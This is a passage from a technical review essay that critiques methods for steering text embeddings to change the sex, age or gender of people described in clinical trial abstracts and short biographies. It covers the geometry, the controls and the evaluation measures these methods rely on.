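With a heavy penalty on large weights, the support vector machine gives the mean difference, including the 0.2. With almost no penalty, it would still give (2, 0, 0) here, because some mix of the male texts matches some mix of the female texts on topic and style. Real abstracts are unlikely to match this closely, and Ondov and colleagues don't report the penalty they used.

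Nobody has measured how much stereotyped content GPT-4o added to these abstracts. In *ProText* (2026), GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote texts in other styles, such as a more humorous one. The models sometimes gave a gender to people whose gender the original left open, and these additions followed stereotypes. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) cites Zack and colleagues, who asked GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o, to describe a patient with a particular condition. GPT-4 nearly always described patients from certain demographic groups, exaggerating the real differences.

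Both findings make stereotyped rewriting plausible, but neither is a direct test of it. The *ProText* prompts didn't include an instruction to change gender. Zack and colleagues started with a condition and looked at the patient's sex, whereas Ondov's rewrites start with a target sex and could add content to match it.

Swapping the gendered words in a text is harder than it looks. Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, asked ChatGPT to swap only the gendered words in the opening of *The Great Gatsby*. It correctly changed the pronouns of the narrator's dog but didn't change "a Finnish woman", who makes the bed and cooks breakfast. Draelos attributes the error to stereotypes about who does housework, which could be right, but a single error can't establish the cause.

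Ondov's team checked every rewrite for the participants' sex, so they would have caught an error like that. Small additions are much harder to spot. If six of the 25 abstracts rewritten for men gain a passing reference to fitness, each may look fine by itself, but together they shift the average.

Even with a perfect rewriter, d would not represent only sex, because it also includes the embedding model's own associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues found gender stereotypes along the gender direction of their word embeddings. If bge-large has similar associations, changing "men" to "women" in an otherwise identical abstract might move its embedding slightly towards topics common in texts about women, and balancing the abstracts can't remove this effect.

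### Swapping words instead

Rewriting examples to balance the genders is an established technique called counterfactual data augmentation. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu et al., 2018) introduced it to reduce bias in language systems. The simplest version swaps words using a fixed list of pairs, such as "he" and "she", and adds the swapped texts to the originals. A model then trains on both "the woman cleaned the kitchen" and "the man cleaned the kitchen", so cleaning kitchens no longer predicts gender.

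Lu and colleagues wanted to break the link between gender and everything else, while Ondov's team wanted to isolate gender. The same doubled data can do both, because a word like "kitchen" that appears equally often with men and with women contributes nothing to the difference between the two groups.

Blind swapping makes mistakes, so later versions added rules. Lu and colleagues stopped the program from changing "Queen Elizabeth" to "King Elizabeth", and Hall Maudslay and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, added swaps for people's names. Swapping still works on newer models. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the pronouns in training documents that mention stereotyped professions, which reduced gender bias in language models of two sizes.

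One big advantage of word lists over GPT-4o is that they leave the rest of the text unchanged. Draelos built a list of more than 930 swaps and used a language model only to choose between forms such as "him" and "his". The program can still miss gendered words. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) also uses a word list, partly because a language model "could itself introduce demographic changes". However, its rules miss names and indirect clues, and they also swap words about people other than the intended subject.

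A word list might have worked nearly as well as GPT-4o for the sex vector. Trial abstracts rarely name participants, and the searches had already removed most sex-specific conditions. Swapping "men" for "women" and "boys" for "girls" would have made many of the needed changes while hardly altering style or length. It would still miss indirect clues, such as a hormone level that is normal only in men. Running both methods on the same 50 abstracts and comparing the vectors would show how much difference GPT-4o made.

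Unlike sex, age can't be covered by a list of word pairs, because an abstract can express it as a mean of 9.2 years, a school grade or a dose based on body weight.

Another option is to write matched examples from scratch. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) generated 100 subjects per concept and put each into a pair of short sentences, such as "an engineer is young" and "an engineer is old". Only the last word differs, so differences in topic and style can't affect the vector. However, these sentences look nothing like trial abstracts. An abstract's embedding may represent its participants' age differently from how a four-word sentence's embedding represents "old", so the vector might not suit ctELM. Ondov's rewrites are less tightly controlled but much closer to the texts the vector has to change.

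Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, treat building the two groups as the central problem in steering. They warn that if the groups differ in length, sentence structure or format, the vector can capture those features instead of the concept. Their solution uses lists of clues, as in a guessing game. The list might be money, finance, teller and account for "bank", and money, finance, bonds and reserve for "treasury". The shared clues keep both lists on the same subject, so the difference should come from the clues they don't share.

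A language model generates 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters reduce them to about 130. The first filter removes giveaway clues and lists of clearly unequal length. The second uses a language model to check that each pair is balanced and that its clues fit. The third tests whether a classifier can distinguish the two kinds of list using the hidden states of the model to be steered. The fourth removes near-duplicates.

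Wang and colleagues also used this method to make a model refuse harmful requests, and compared the resulting vector with a standard one built from multiple-choice questions. On a scale from 0 to 2, their vector raised refusal of harmful requests from 0.46 to 1.66, while the standard one raised it to 1.36. Unwanted refusal of harmless requests was 0.28 with their vector and 0.58 with the standard one. But they also changed the whole format of the examples and averaged three vectors, so these results don't isolate the effect of the filters.

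### A hundred points in 1,024 dimensions

With 100 abstracts and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, a classifier would sort all its training texts correctly whatever the labels were, so perfect training accuracy doesn't show that it has found the concept.

Each extra dimension gives a linear boundary more freedom, and each extra point adds a constraint. If three points on a sheet of paper are not all on one line, a straight line can separate the red points from the blue ones however they are coloured. Four points at the corners of a square can be coloured in 16 ways, and a line can separate the colours in 14 of them. It fails in the two where opposite corners match and adjacent corners differ.

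Cover's theorem gives the exact count. In the form that *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) uses, for p points in n dimensions and a flat boundary through the origin, the number of labellings that can be separated is

2 × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, n−1)]

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from a. The points must be in general position, which means that no n or fewer of them are linearly dependent. Real embeddings should almost always meet this condition.

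With p = 100 and n = 1,024, the sum includes every non-zero term C(99, k), so it equals 2⁹⁹. Doubling it gives 2¹⁰⁰, the number of ways to label 100 points with two labels. A boundary therefore exists for every labeling, including one assigned by tossing a coin. The chance that a boundary can separate randomly labeled abstracts falls to one half only at p = 2n, or 2,048 abstracts.

So perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the classifier found sex or age. The classifier has to be tested on abstracts it did not train on, and the paired design makes it easy to set up that test incorrectly.

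A random split can make a useful vector look worse than it is by separating the men's and women's versions of the same trial. If the men's version of a knee trial is in the training set and the women's version is in the test set, a classifier that has partly memorised topics will tend to label the women's version male. With no real signal, accuracy could even fall below 50%. Wang and colleagues' separability check has this flaw because they divide individual lists between training and testing without keeping pairs together.

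Keeping each abstract and its rewrite in the same fold, the part of the data held out for one round of testing, solves this. With 50 pairs, a researcher could run ten rounds, training on 45 pairs and testing on a different five each time. The researcher can then check whether the classifier scores the male version of each unseen trial higher than the female version. Topic can hardly affect the result, since both versions have the same topic. By chance, the classifier would usually get between 18 and 32 of the 50 pairs right, so getting 45 right would be convincing.

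High held-out accuracy wouldn't guarantee a good steering direction, because many different boundaries may sort the same abstracts correctly. A second check is to leave out some examples and see how much the vector changes. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, did this for 18 combinations of language model and dataset. They refitted the classifier 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the examples, and compared the resulting directions. The median cosine similarity, averaged over layers, was 0.90 when they tuned the penalty on large weights and 0.81 when they kept it fixed. Directions computed as the difference between class means were even more stable.

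Running the same test on Ondov's data, dropping ten pairs at a time, would take seconds on an ordinary computer. Ondov and colleagues report neither held-out accuracy nor stability for their two vectors. Their evidence that the vectors capture sex and age comes from the abstracts that ctELM generated with the vectors applied.

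## Moving clinical trials along the sex and age vectors

Ondov and colleagues used both vectors in the same way. They took the embedding z of a trial in one sex or one age group, added α times the vector v, rescaled the sum to length 1 and had ctELM write an abstract from the result:

z' = (z + αv) / ‖z + αv‖

For the sex vector, one sign of α moves a trial towards men and the other moves it towards women. The sum of the trial's embedding and α times the vector was rescaled to length 1, because bge-large embeddings have that length and ctELM had never been trained on any other. The prompt asked for the text of the abstract as usual and didn't mention sex or age, so any systematic change in the participants had to come from the embedding.

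### How far a step turns the embedding

After rescaling, only the direction of the sum matters, so the addition amounts to a rotation. Assume for now that v also has length 1 and is at right angles to z. We can then write z as (1, 0) and v as (0, 1). With α = 0.5, the sum is (1, 0.5), which has length 1.118, and dividing by that length gives (0.894, 0.447). The cosine similarity between the original and the moved embedding is the first of these numbers, 0.89, so the embedding has turned by about 27 degrees. For any α,

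cos(z, z') = 1 / √(1 + α²)

At α = 1 the similarity is 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 adds only 18 degrees, and no α, however large, can turn the embedding by more than 90 degrees.

At α = 1 the moved embedding is made of equal parts trial and sex vector. Since every trial receives the same v, steering also makes different trials more alike. If two trials start with a cosine similarity of s, and both are at right angles to v, their similarity after the move is

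(s + α²) / (1 + α²)

| α | Angle turned | Similarity to the original | Similarity between two trials that started at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 14° | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.45 | 0.94 |

The information that distinguishes the two trials remains, but it takes up a smaller share of each embedding. ctELM already confuses related drugs when it decodes unmoved embeddings, so it might well confuse more of them at higher strengths.

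A similarity of 0.71 is lower than it sounds. ctELM uses the embedding model *bge-large-en-v1.5*, whose developers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence write on its model card that similarities from their BGE models fall roughly between 0.6 and 1, so a score above 0.5 doesn't show that two texts are alike. They recommend version 1.5 because it eases this problem, so its scores may spread out somewhat more. Even so, rotating an embedding by 45 degrees could move it about as far from the original as an unrelated text would be.

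All these angles depend on the assumption that v has length 1. Ondov and colleagues fitted the vectors with a standard support vector machine, whose raw weights can have any length, and don't state the length of their vectors. A classifier that separates all its examples with the standard margin gives the male and female versions of a trial scores at least 2 apart. If the embeddings of the two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, which is a guess, they are 0.32 apart, and the weights need a length of at least 6.3 to produce a score gap of 2. Adding a vector of that length at α = 1 would turn the embedding by about 81 degrees and leave very little of the original trial in it.

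The reported results don't look like that, because the abstracts still matched the moved embeddings fairly well at α = 1. Length 1 is the more likely reading, and readers can check it in the public code.

### Switching the participants' sex

For each vector, Ondov and colleagues tested a range of strengths on groups of 50 trials. GPT-4o then labelled the participants' sex or age in every abstract that ctELM wrote, and in the original abstracts for comparison.

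With α around 1 or −1, the sex vector completely changed men's trials into women's trials and vice versa, and the age vector did the same for children's and older adults' trials. At lower strengths of the sex vector, some abstracts described only men, some described only women and some were neutral.

GPT-4o had to label the sex in each abstract "female" if it mentioned women or females as participants, "male" if it mentioned men or males, and "neutral" if it mentioned both or gave only a number of participants. It could use only explicit statements and could not infer sex from the disease. This is a good rule because, if the vector had pushed trials towards prostate cancer without changing the stated participants, GPT-4o should not have counted them as men's trials.

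However, the label doesn't detect unrelated changes, so an abstract that now describes men but also introduces a new disease counts as a success. "Neutral" also covers trials that enrol both sexes, where the population has changed, and trials that don't mention sex, where steering may only have removed a word.

The mixture at lower strengths has two possible explanations, neither of which requires a halfway state between male and female. Trials start at different places along the vector, and some contain more clues to the participants' sex than others, so they may switch at different values of α. ctELM also chooses words partly at random, so the same moved embedding could produce a men's trial on one run and a women's trial on the next. Decoding each embedding many times would distinguish these explanations. If the variation is mostly between trials, computing α separately for each input,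 as Zhang and colleagues did for toxic language, might switch them more evenly.

### Ages nobody put into the vector

Lower strengths of the age vector produced some abstracts with participants between childhood and old age, and others with participants at both extremes. Ondov and colleagues say the vector can induce these intermediate ages. That would be impressive, because they had fitted it only on the two extremes, without any data on where the ages in between should fall.

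The optimistic explanation is that bge-large already arranges trials roughly in order of age. Moving an embedding partway from children towards older adults would then bring it near trials in middle-aged people, and ctELM would describe a trial like those. In that case, examples from the two extreme age groups would be enough to recover the whole age scale.

But the labelling rules allow a duller explanation. GPT-4o had to return one number for each abstract. If the abstract gave a mean age, GPT-4o used that. If it gave a range, GPT-4o took the midpoint, so "30 to 50 years" became 40. If it gave no figures, GPT-4o was to infer the likeliest average from the words for the population, using a fixed list:

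| Population term | Age assigned |
|---|---|
| Child (6–12) | 9 |
| Adolescent (13–18) | 15.5 |
| Adult (19–44) | 31.5 |
| Middle Aged (45–64) | 54.5 |
| Aged (65 and over) | 75 |

A point at 31.5 may therefore come from an abstract that says only "adults". Many trials in "adults with osteoarthritis" have participants in their sixties, but the rule would still assign those trials 31.5. A trial that accepts anyone from 10 to 80 would appear at 45, even though its participants are not especially middle-aged.

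GPT-4o also had to give a number for age and could not answer "unknown". As an embedding moves away from children and towards older adults, its indication of age may become unclear, and ctELM may then write about "patients" without giving an age. A typical adult age would be a natural guess for such an abstract, so some of the in-between ages could be the equivalent of "neutral" for sex.

Age also does not seem to rise steadily with the steering strength α. If it did, trials that started with children of similar ages should grow older by similar amounts at the same strength. Instead, some had already reached old age while others had hardly changed. In at least some trials, age seems to jump abruptly, at a strength that differs from trial to trial.

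Reading the in-between abstracts would help a lot to settle this. A stated mean age of 47 is much better evidence than the word "adults", but the published plot shows both as the same kind of point. The best evidence would be an embedding that ctELM repeatedly decodes as a trial of middle-aged people. An embedding that decodes to trials of nine-year-olds half the time and 75-year-olds the other half would average 42 without ever producing one.

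### Whether the rest of the trial survived

Ondov and colleagues report that semantic consistency remained relatively high as α increased, though it dropped somewhat where the change of participants was complete. This measure compares the new abstract with the moved embedding z', not with the original trial, so it doesn't show that the drug, disease and design stayed the same.

An abstract's similarity to z' puts only loose limits on its similarity to the original trial. When the team averaged the embeddings of two trials and decoded the result, the version of ctELM they used for steering scored a cosine similarity of 0.82, which is an angle of 35 degrees. That score is a reasonable benchmark for an embedding that belongs to no real text. If z' is 45 degrees from the original, an abstract 35 degrees from z' can be anywhere from 10 to 80 degrees from the original, which is a similarity between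 0.98 and 0.18. BGE scores rarely get near 0.18, but this range still includes nearly all of their usual values.

The drop at full strength isn't necessarily a bad sign either. Suppose the ideal rewritten trial, with only the sex changed, lies at z + 0.3v before rescaling. It is 17 degrees from the original, while the moved embedding at α = 1 is 45 degrees from the original. The ideal text would then score 0.88 on semantic consistency. A text that exaggerated everything in the vector, and lay at z + 0.6v, would score 0.97. If the sex vector contains some stereotyped content, ctELM can therefore score higher on semantic consistency by adding that content.

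Comparing the new abstract with the original one would be better, but cosine similarity is a poor way to check individual facts. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) took short texts from five sources, including PubMed abstracts, and had a language model write two versions of each: a near-copy with one fact changed, such as magnesium to beryllium, and a rewrite that kept every fact but used different wording. With the tested embedding model, the near-copies had an average similarity of 0.99 to the original, compared with 0.83 for the faithful rewrites. The false version was closer to the original in 99.58% of 8,327 cases.

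The comparison puts the rewrites at a disadvantage because they were about five times as long as the originals, and longer rewrites scored lower. But texts with a wrong fact scored 0.99, so high similarity does not prove that a rewrite kept the correct drug or patient number. Even after Adeola trained the model specifically to prefer the faithful version, it chose the false one about 70% of the time.

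That embedding model was much smaller than bge-large, and some evidence suggests that the BGE family does better. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited software that treats two texts as equivalent when their cosine similarity passes a cutoff. One such check missed all 56 changes of meaning. In one case, an instruction to withhold a study drug became an instruction to administer it, and the two texts had a similarity of 0.96. Changed quantities were among the errors the check was worst at detecting.

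Frias then compared paraphrases and reversals that had equal word overlap with the original. A BGE model ranked a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the task. This suggests that BGE embeddings reflect some changes in meaning, but the test used only ten pairs of each kind, and the best cutoff varied with the amount of word overlap. A steered abstract can differ from its original in both wording and facts, and a single similarity score can't distinguish between these changes.

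Ondov and colleagues repeated their plausibility test on steered abstracts, with GPT-4o as the judge and trial registration numbers removed. GPT-4o mistook the generated abstract for the real one 39% of the time when the embedding was not moved, 38% when it was moved along the sex vector and 40% when it was moved along the age vector. These differences are well within the variation between repeated runs.

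Moving the embeddings therefore did not visibly reduce plausibility at a strength of 0.5 in either direction, the only strength at which plausibility was tested. The participants changed completely only at a strength of around 1, where the embedding has turned considerably further. The plausibility score also doesn't measure whether the treatment stayed the same, since an equally believable trial of a different antibiotic would score just as well.

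Ondov and colleagues already had two better tools for evaluating the steered abstracts. They had used a language model to check whether unsteered reconstructions described the same trial as the originals, and they could have used it on the steered abstracts too by removing the question about the population. They also had the 50 hand-checked rewrites for the other sex, which are close to what perfect steering should produce. They don't report either comparison, or how often steering changed the drug, disease or design.

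### Reused trials and a missing control

The steered trials were probably the ones used to fit the vectors. Ondov and colleagues don't say so, but the fitting set had 50 abstracts for each sex and 50 for each age group, half real and half rewritten, and the results are also for groups of 50. Their workflow diagram shows only one collection of trials.

Reuse can help because the weights of a support vector machine are a sum of the embeddings it trained on:

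w = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢzᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 for a men's abstract and −1 for a women's abstract, and aᵢ is zero or positive. A step towards men therefore adds a little of each men's abstract and subtracts a little of each women's abstract, provided its aᵢ is non-zero. If the set includes the trial being steered, the step may add part of that trial's own rewrite for men, which is almost the desired answer.

I expect the benefit to be small because, with weights spread evenly over 50 pairs, each pair contributes only about a fiftieth of the vector.

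GPT-4o also judged the written abstracts, so the evaluation didn't rely on the classifier alone. Still, the next 25 results from each PubMed search would have provided fresh trials with little extra work.

The experiment also has no random-direction control. In 1,024 dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given vector, with a typical cosine similarity of about ±0.03. Adding one at α = 1 would turn the embedding by the same 45 degrees without targeting sex or age.

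The random-vector control is hardly needed for the full switch of sex, because the same vector produced men with one sign and women with the other, which a general disturbance wouldn't do. The control matters more for the neutral abstracts and the in-between ages. If ctELM writes a typical trial whenever an embedding is unusual, random vectors would also turn single-sex trials into mixed ones and children into "adults". They would also show how many drugs and diseases change under any shift of that size, as a baseline for the unintended changes the sex vector causes.

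### New participants, new protections

Ondov and colleagues say these abstracts are still far from becoming real studies, because judging whether a drug, a disease and a population belong together takes deep expertise in the field. They also warn that changing the participants may bring in people, such as children and pregnant women, who have further protections under the Common Rule, the main US federal policy on research with human participants. They add that a system may not account for these protections.

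The age vector is designed to change the age of a trial's participants. At full strength it can turn a drug trial in 75-year-olds into one in nine-year-olds, who can't legally consent for themselves and may need a different dose. ctELM could write a fluent abstract that keeps the adult dose and omits the parents' permission, and the abstract would still count as a success by GPT-4o's age label. Ondov and colleagues want clinicians and bioethicists involved before anyone puts the method to practical use.

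## Changing gender in short biographies

Short biographies are good for testing whether steering can change a person's gender without changing other details, such as occupation. The Bias in Bios dataset labels each biography with both gender and occupation. If steering turns a male surgeon's biography into a woman's, the text should still describe a surgeon.

### An occupation to preserve

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the dataset for *Bias in Bios*, a study of gender bias in software that guesses people's occupations. They searched a public archive of web pages for lines that start with a name and an occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and inferred gender from the pronouns. This gave 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, with a median length of 72 tokens. They removed the sentence naming the occupation from each biography and trained classifiers to predict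 the occupation from the rest.

The simplest classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. When the team removed first names and swapped the pronouns and titles, the predicted occupation changed for 4.6% to 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier. They point out that this swap shows only what the classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's words. If the person had actually been of the other gender, the biography might differ in other ways too, because much else in a life is correlated with gender.

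Deleting names, pronouns and titles didn't hide gender. With equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, a classifier still predicted gender correctly 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, partly from words such as "husband" and "mother". A counterfactual biography should change those words but keep the person's medical specialty, even if that specialty is more common among women.

### Moving one group onto the other

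In *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025) changed the gender in a biography's embedding and decoded the result with a version of Vec2Text they had fine-tuned on biographies. They wanted to learn from the changed words what the embedding model, GTR-base, associates with gender.

The simplest way to change the gender is to add the difference between the two groups' means. *Representation Surgery* (2024) shows that this is the smallest change, in average squared distance, that gives the moved group the same mean as the target group.

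Two groups with the same average can still differ in spread. Linear optimal transport matches the spread too. Optimal transport means moving one cloud of points onto another while keeping the total squared distance as small as possible. For bell-shaped clouds, the solution, as given in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), is

T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁), with A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

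Here m₁ and Σ₁ are the average and covariance of the starting group, and m₂ and Σ₂ are those of the target group. In one dimension, A is the ratio of the standard deviations, σ₂/σ₁. Suppose women's biographies average −1 on some coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, and men's average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. A woman's biography at −2 is one standard deviation below the women's average, so T moves it to one standard deviation below the men's average, which is −1. Adding the difference between the averages, which is 2, would move it to 0. If the two groups have the same covariance, the two methods give the same result.

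Avitan and colleagues call their version of linear optimal transport MiMiC. They also tested MiMiC+, which adds twice the difference between the group means, so that the average biography moves three times that distance in total. The printed formula has the sign reversed, which would push biographies back towards their original gender and doesn't fit the results. A third method, LEACE, removes gender instead of switching it. It changes the embeddings as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict gender better than always guessing the more common one.

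Making the two groups' embeddings match conflicts with preserving each person's occupation. Suppose 10% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 1% of the men. If a method made the distribution of the women's embeddings identical to the men's, only 1% would describe nurses, so at least nine in ten of the nurses' embeddings would now describe a different occupation. *MidSteer* (2026) draws the same distinction between matching whole distributions and switching one concept with as little disturbance as possible. Symmetric augmentation, which Ondov and colleagues used for trials, would remove the difference in occupations before averaging. Avitan and colleagues don't report doing this or balancing the occupations in any other way.

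### What readers and word counts found

Five native English speakers judged 100 pairs of texts for each method and direction. After MiMiC, they read 82% of the women's biographies as men's, compared with 3% of the originals. They read 86% of the men's biographies as women's, compared with 10% of the originals. The much larger push in MiMiC+ raised these figures only to 84% and 88%. After LEACE, they read about two thirds of the biographies as men's, whether the original described a woman or a man. This suggests that the decoder tends to write about a man when the embedding doesn't clearly indicate gender.

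The checks on writing quality are less reassuring than Avitan and colleagues suggest. When MiMiC changed women's biographies into men's, readers preferred the grammar of the original in 37 cases and of the new text in 6, and saw no difference in 57. They therefore chose the original in 37 of the 43 cases where they had a preference. The team concluded that the grammar had not become worse, because readers preferred the original in fewer than half of all cases, but this counts every tie against the original.

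As with the trial abstracts, text decoded from the unchanged embedding is a fairer baseline than the original text. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) used this baseline in *Intervention Lens*, an earlier version of the paper. Three students compared texts decoded with and without the intervention. For MiMiC, they rated the writing equally good 73% of the time, preferred the unchanged version 18% of the time and preferred the changed one 9%. Much of the lost quality therefore probably comes from decoding.

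The word counts use the same baseline. When MiMiC changed biographies from male to female, "maternal", "newborn" and "domestic" became more common, and "enterprise" and "hardware" less common. When it changed them from female to male, "developer" and "managers" became more common, and "caring" and "classrooms" less common.

Avitan and colleagues ranked words by the ratio of their frequencies and kept any word that appeared at least five times, so rare words can rank highly by chance. Their word lists also contain fragments like "kau" and long strings of digits. A group of related words changing in frequency together is much better evidence than any single word.

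Some of the edits also changed professional details. MiMiC+ changed a man with the credentials "MD" into a woman with the credentials "RN" (registered nurse). MiMiC replaced a paediatrician's certification from a medical board with one from a nurse practitioners' academy. A Florida lawyer's original biography mentions neither family law nor child custody, but MiMiC added a practice in family law and MiMiC+ added both.

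### Matching by rank

In *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) tries to match the full distributions of the two groups, not just their averages and spreads. The method finds a biography's position relative to others of the same gender, then moves it to the same position among biographies of the other gender.

With one coordinate, matching percentiles is enough to map the men's values to the women's. For example, a man's biography at the 70th percentile of the men's values moves to the 70th percentile of the women's values. If both groups' values follow a bell curve, this gives the same result as linear optimal transport.

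With hundreds of coordinates, matching each one separately would miss the correlations between them. MUtE therefore repeats two steps. It rotates the whole space, in the same way for both genders, so that each new coordinate is a mixture of old ones. It then converts every value to its percentile within its own gender, and that percentile to the matching value on a standard bell curve. With enough repetitions, both groups should approach the same round cloud. If f_M is the complete conversion for men and f_F the one for women, the counterfactual for a man's embedding x is

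x' = f_F⁻¹(f_M(x))

MUtE applies the men's map to the embedding, then the women's map in reverse. The first repetition mostly moves each group's mean to zero, so the overall change largely follows the difference between the means, and later repetitions adjust it.

### The test on 628 biographies

Saillenfest ran MUtE with four repetitions on GTR embeddings and compared it with the mean difference and linear optimal transport. The test used 628 biographies shorter than 32 tokens, decoded with Vec2Text. The correct answer for each biography was the original text with its gendered words swapped by rule.

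BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many of the decoded text's sequences of one to four words also appear in the correct answer. ROUGE measures overlap from 0 to 1, using single words (ROUGE-1), pairs of words (ROUGE-2) or the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order (ROUGE-L). BERTScore compares words by their embeddings in context, so a synonym also raises the score. The gender substitution rate is the share of gendered pronouns and titles in the decoded text that match the intended gender.

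| Source of the embedding | BLEU | ROUGE-1 / 2 / L | BERTScore | Gender substitution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True counterfactual text | 78.68 | 0.92 / 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mean difference | 61.00 | 0.84 / 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Linear optimal transport | 60.45 | 0.85 / 0.65 / 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| MUtE | 32.93 | 0.67 / 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 31.18 | 0.66 / 0.36 / 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

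For the top row, Saillenfest embedded the correct answers and decoded them without steering, so every loss in that row comes from the embedding and decoding. The decoder chose the right gender 98% of the time. The low rate for the mean difference therefore comes from the moved embeddings, not from a general difficulty in writing the right pronouns.

The row also gives a rough way to divide the lost overlap. Decoding accounts for about 21 BLEU points, the gap between 78.68 and a perfect score. The mean difference loses another 18 and MUtE another 46. The division is rough partly because the decoder may do worse on an embedding that no real text has. Ondov and colleagues could have run the same control by decoding the embeddings of their hand-checked rewrites.

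Saillenfest argues that the two simpler methods keep more of the wording because they hardly change the text, and that MUtE makes the deeper alterations needed for a real change of gender. The first claim is partly right, but "hardly" is too strong. The simpler methods' gender substitution rates, 0.46 and 0.65, would be close to zero if the embeddings had not moved, so these methods do change gender, but only partly. For example, one biography changed by linear optimal transport begins "He received her BA".

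The texts in the top row contradict the second claim, because they have the right gender and still keep most of the wording. MUtE correctly changed every pronoun in the same biography, but it also made two changes unrelated to gender, moving a college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina and attributing the PhD to an invented "Eric University".

A rough calculation suggests that pronouns account for only part of the lost wording. In the two original biographies that Saillenfest prints, about one word in ten is a gendered pronoun. At that rate, missed pronouns would explain about 0.03 of the 0.07 that linear optimal transport loses in ROUGE-1 compared with the top row. They would explain only about 0.01 of the 0.25 that MUtE loses, so nearly all of MUtE's loss is other content.

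MUtE's curved, many-step map doesn't seem to explain why it switches more pronouns than the simpler methods. A linear map that Saillenfest fitted to imitate MUtE's output reached a substitution rate of 0.92, higher than MUtE itself. The simpler methods may only have needed a larger step. Saillenfest tested them at only one strength, so it's unclear whether mean difference at a higher strength could switch as many pronouns as MUtE while keeping more of the text.

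The 628 biographies within the 32-token limit are less than 1% of the test set, and most biographies in the dataset are more than twice as long. A text this short has only a sentence or two, so there are few pronouns to keep consistent and few facts to lose. A longer text has more facts to fit into an embedding of the same size. Results would probably be worse for a typical biography, and these results are weak evidence about trial abstracts, which are much longer.

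### Slips and stereotypes

Some changes beyond pronouns are correct. If a man becomes a woman, a new first name is reasonable, and "his wife" may need to become "her husband". But if the swapping rules used for automatic scoring cover only pronouns and titles, BLEU penalises a decoder for correctly changing "mother" to "father", and the gender substitution rate doesn't count the change.

The college's new location is simply an error. Avitan and colleagues note that their decoder often alters numbers and places even when the embedding is unchanged. Such errors should be about equally common whether the edit changes men to women or women to men, whereas a change tied to gender should reverse with the direction. For example, if changing men to women turns doctors into nurses, changing women to men should turn nurses into doctors.

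Changing "MD" to "RN" is also an error if the goal is an accurate counterfactual, but it is informative about the vector. Avitan and colleagues take such changes as evidence that language models encode subtle cues correlated with gender. That is plausible, but the stereotype could come from the embedding model (here GTR) or from the examples, if nursing is more common among the women in the dataset. The same was true of the trial vectors.

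Swapping only the gendered words in each biography and averaging the change in its embedding could distinguish between these explanations. Both versions in each pair have the same occupation, so if the average change still points towards nursing, the association must come from GTR. Saillenfest already has the embeddings for 628 such pairs, but doesn't report this comparison.

Neither study reports how often the occupation survived in the decoded text, although the dataset labels occupation. An occupation classifier could check this, with text decoded from the unchanged embedding as a baseline. The classifier would have to ignore gendered words, because De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that swapping pronouns alone can change the predicted occupation.

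In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset to find a gender direction in the hidden states of Google's Gemma-2-2B. They steered the model as it continued prompts about male-dominated jobs, such as a technology company's chief executive, and judged the text by its gendered pronouns. Pronouns alone don't show whether steering changed other details, so a text that turned a doctor into a nurse would still count as a complete success if its pronouns were right.

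### Training a fairer classifier

Avitan and colleagues also used the changed biographies for counterfactual data augmentation, adding them to an occupation classifier's training data with their original occupation labels. For each occupation, they calculated the gap between the shares of men and women whose occupation the classifier identified correctly. They measured bias as the root mean square of these gaps over all occupations.

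| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.42 | 14.27 |
| Biographies without gendered words | 85.33 | 11.22 |
| Originals plus LEACE versions | 86.59 | 12.95 |
| Originals plus MiMiC versions | 86.12 | 12.13 |
| Originals plus MiMiC+ versions | 85.76 | 10.59 |

All three additions reduced the gap with little or no loss of accuracy, but only MiMiC+ did better than deleting the gendered words. Avitan and colleagues also found that MiMiC+ overused stereotypes, so the worst counterfactuals produced the fairest classifier. A plausible reason is that when a biography now describes a nurse but still has the label "physician", the classifier learns to rely less on clues associated with gender. A fairer classifier is therefore not evidence that the counterfactuals were accurate.

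Saillenfest ran a similar experiment without decoding the embeddings into text, adding 50,000 counterfactual embeddings to 50,000 originals. Linear optimal transport and MUtE both cut the gap from 0.171 to 0.099. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 73.3% with linear optimal transport, but only to 75.6% with MUtE. MUtE may therefore preserve occupation better than its garbled texts suggest, although the main fairness tests used embeddings from a different model, BERT.

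## Changing a chatbot's picture of its user's age and gender

The vectors in the previous sections changed the people described in a text. Steering can also change the information about the user in a chatbot's hidden states, and so change the answer the user gets, without needing a decoder.

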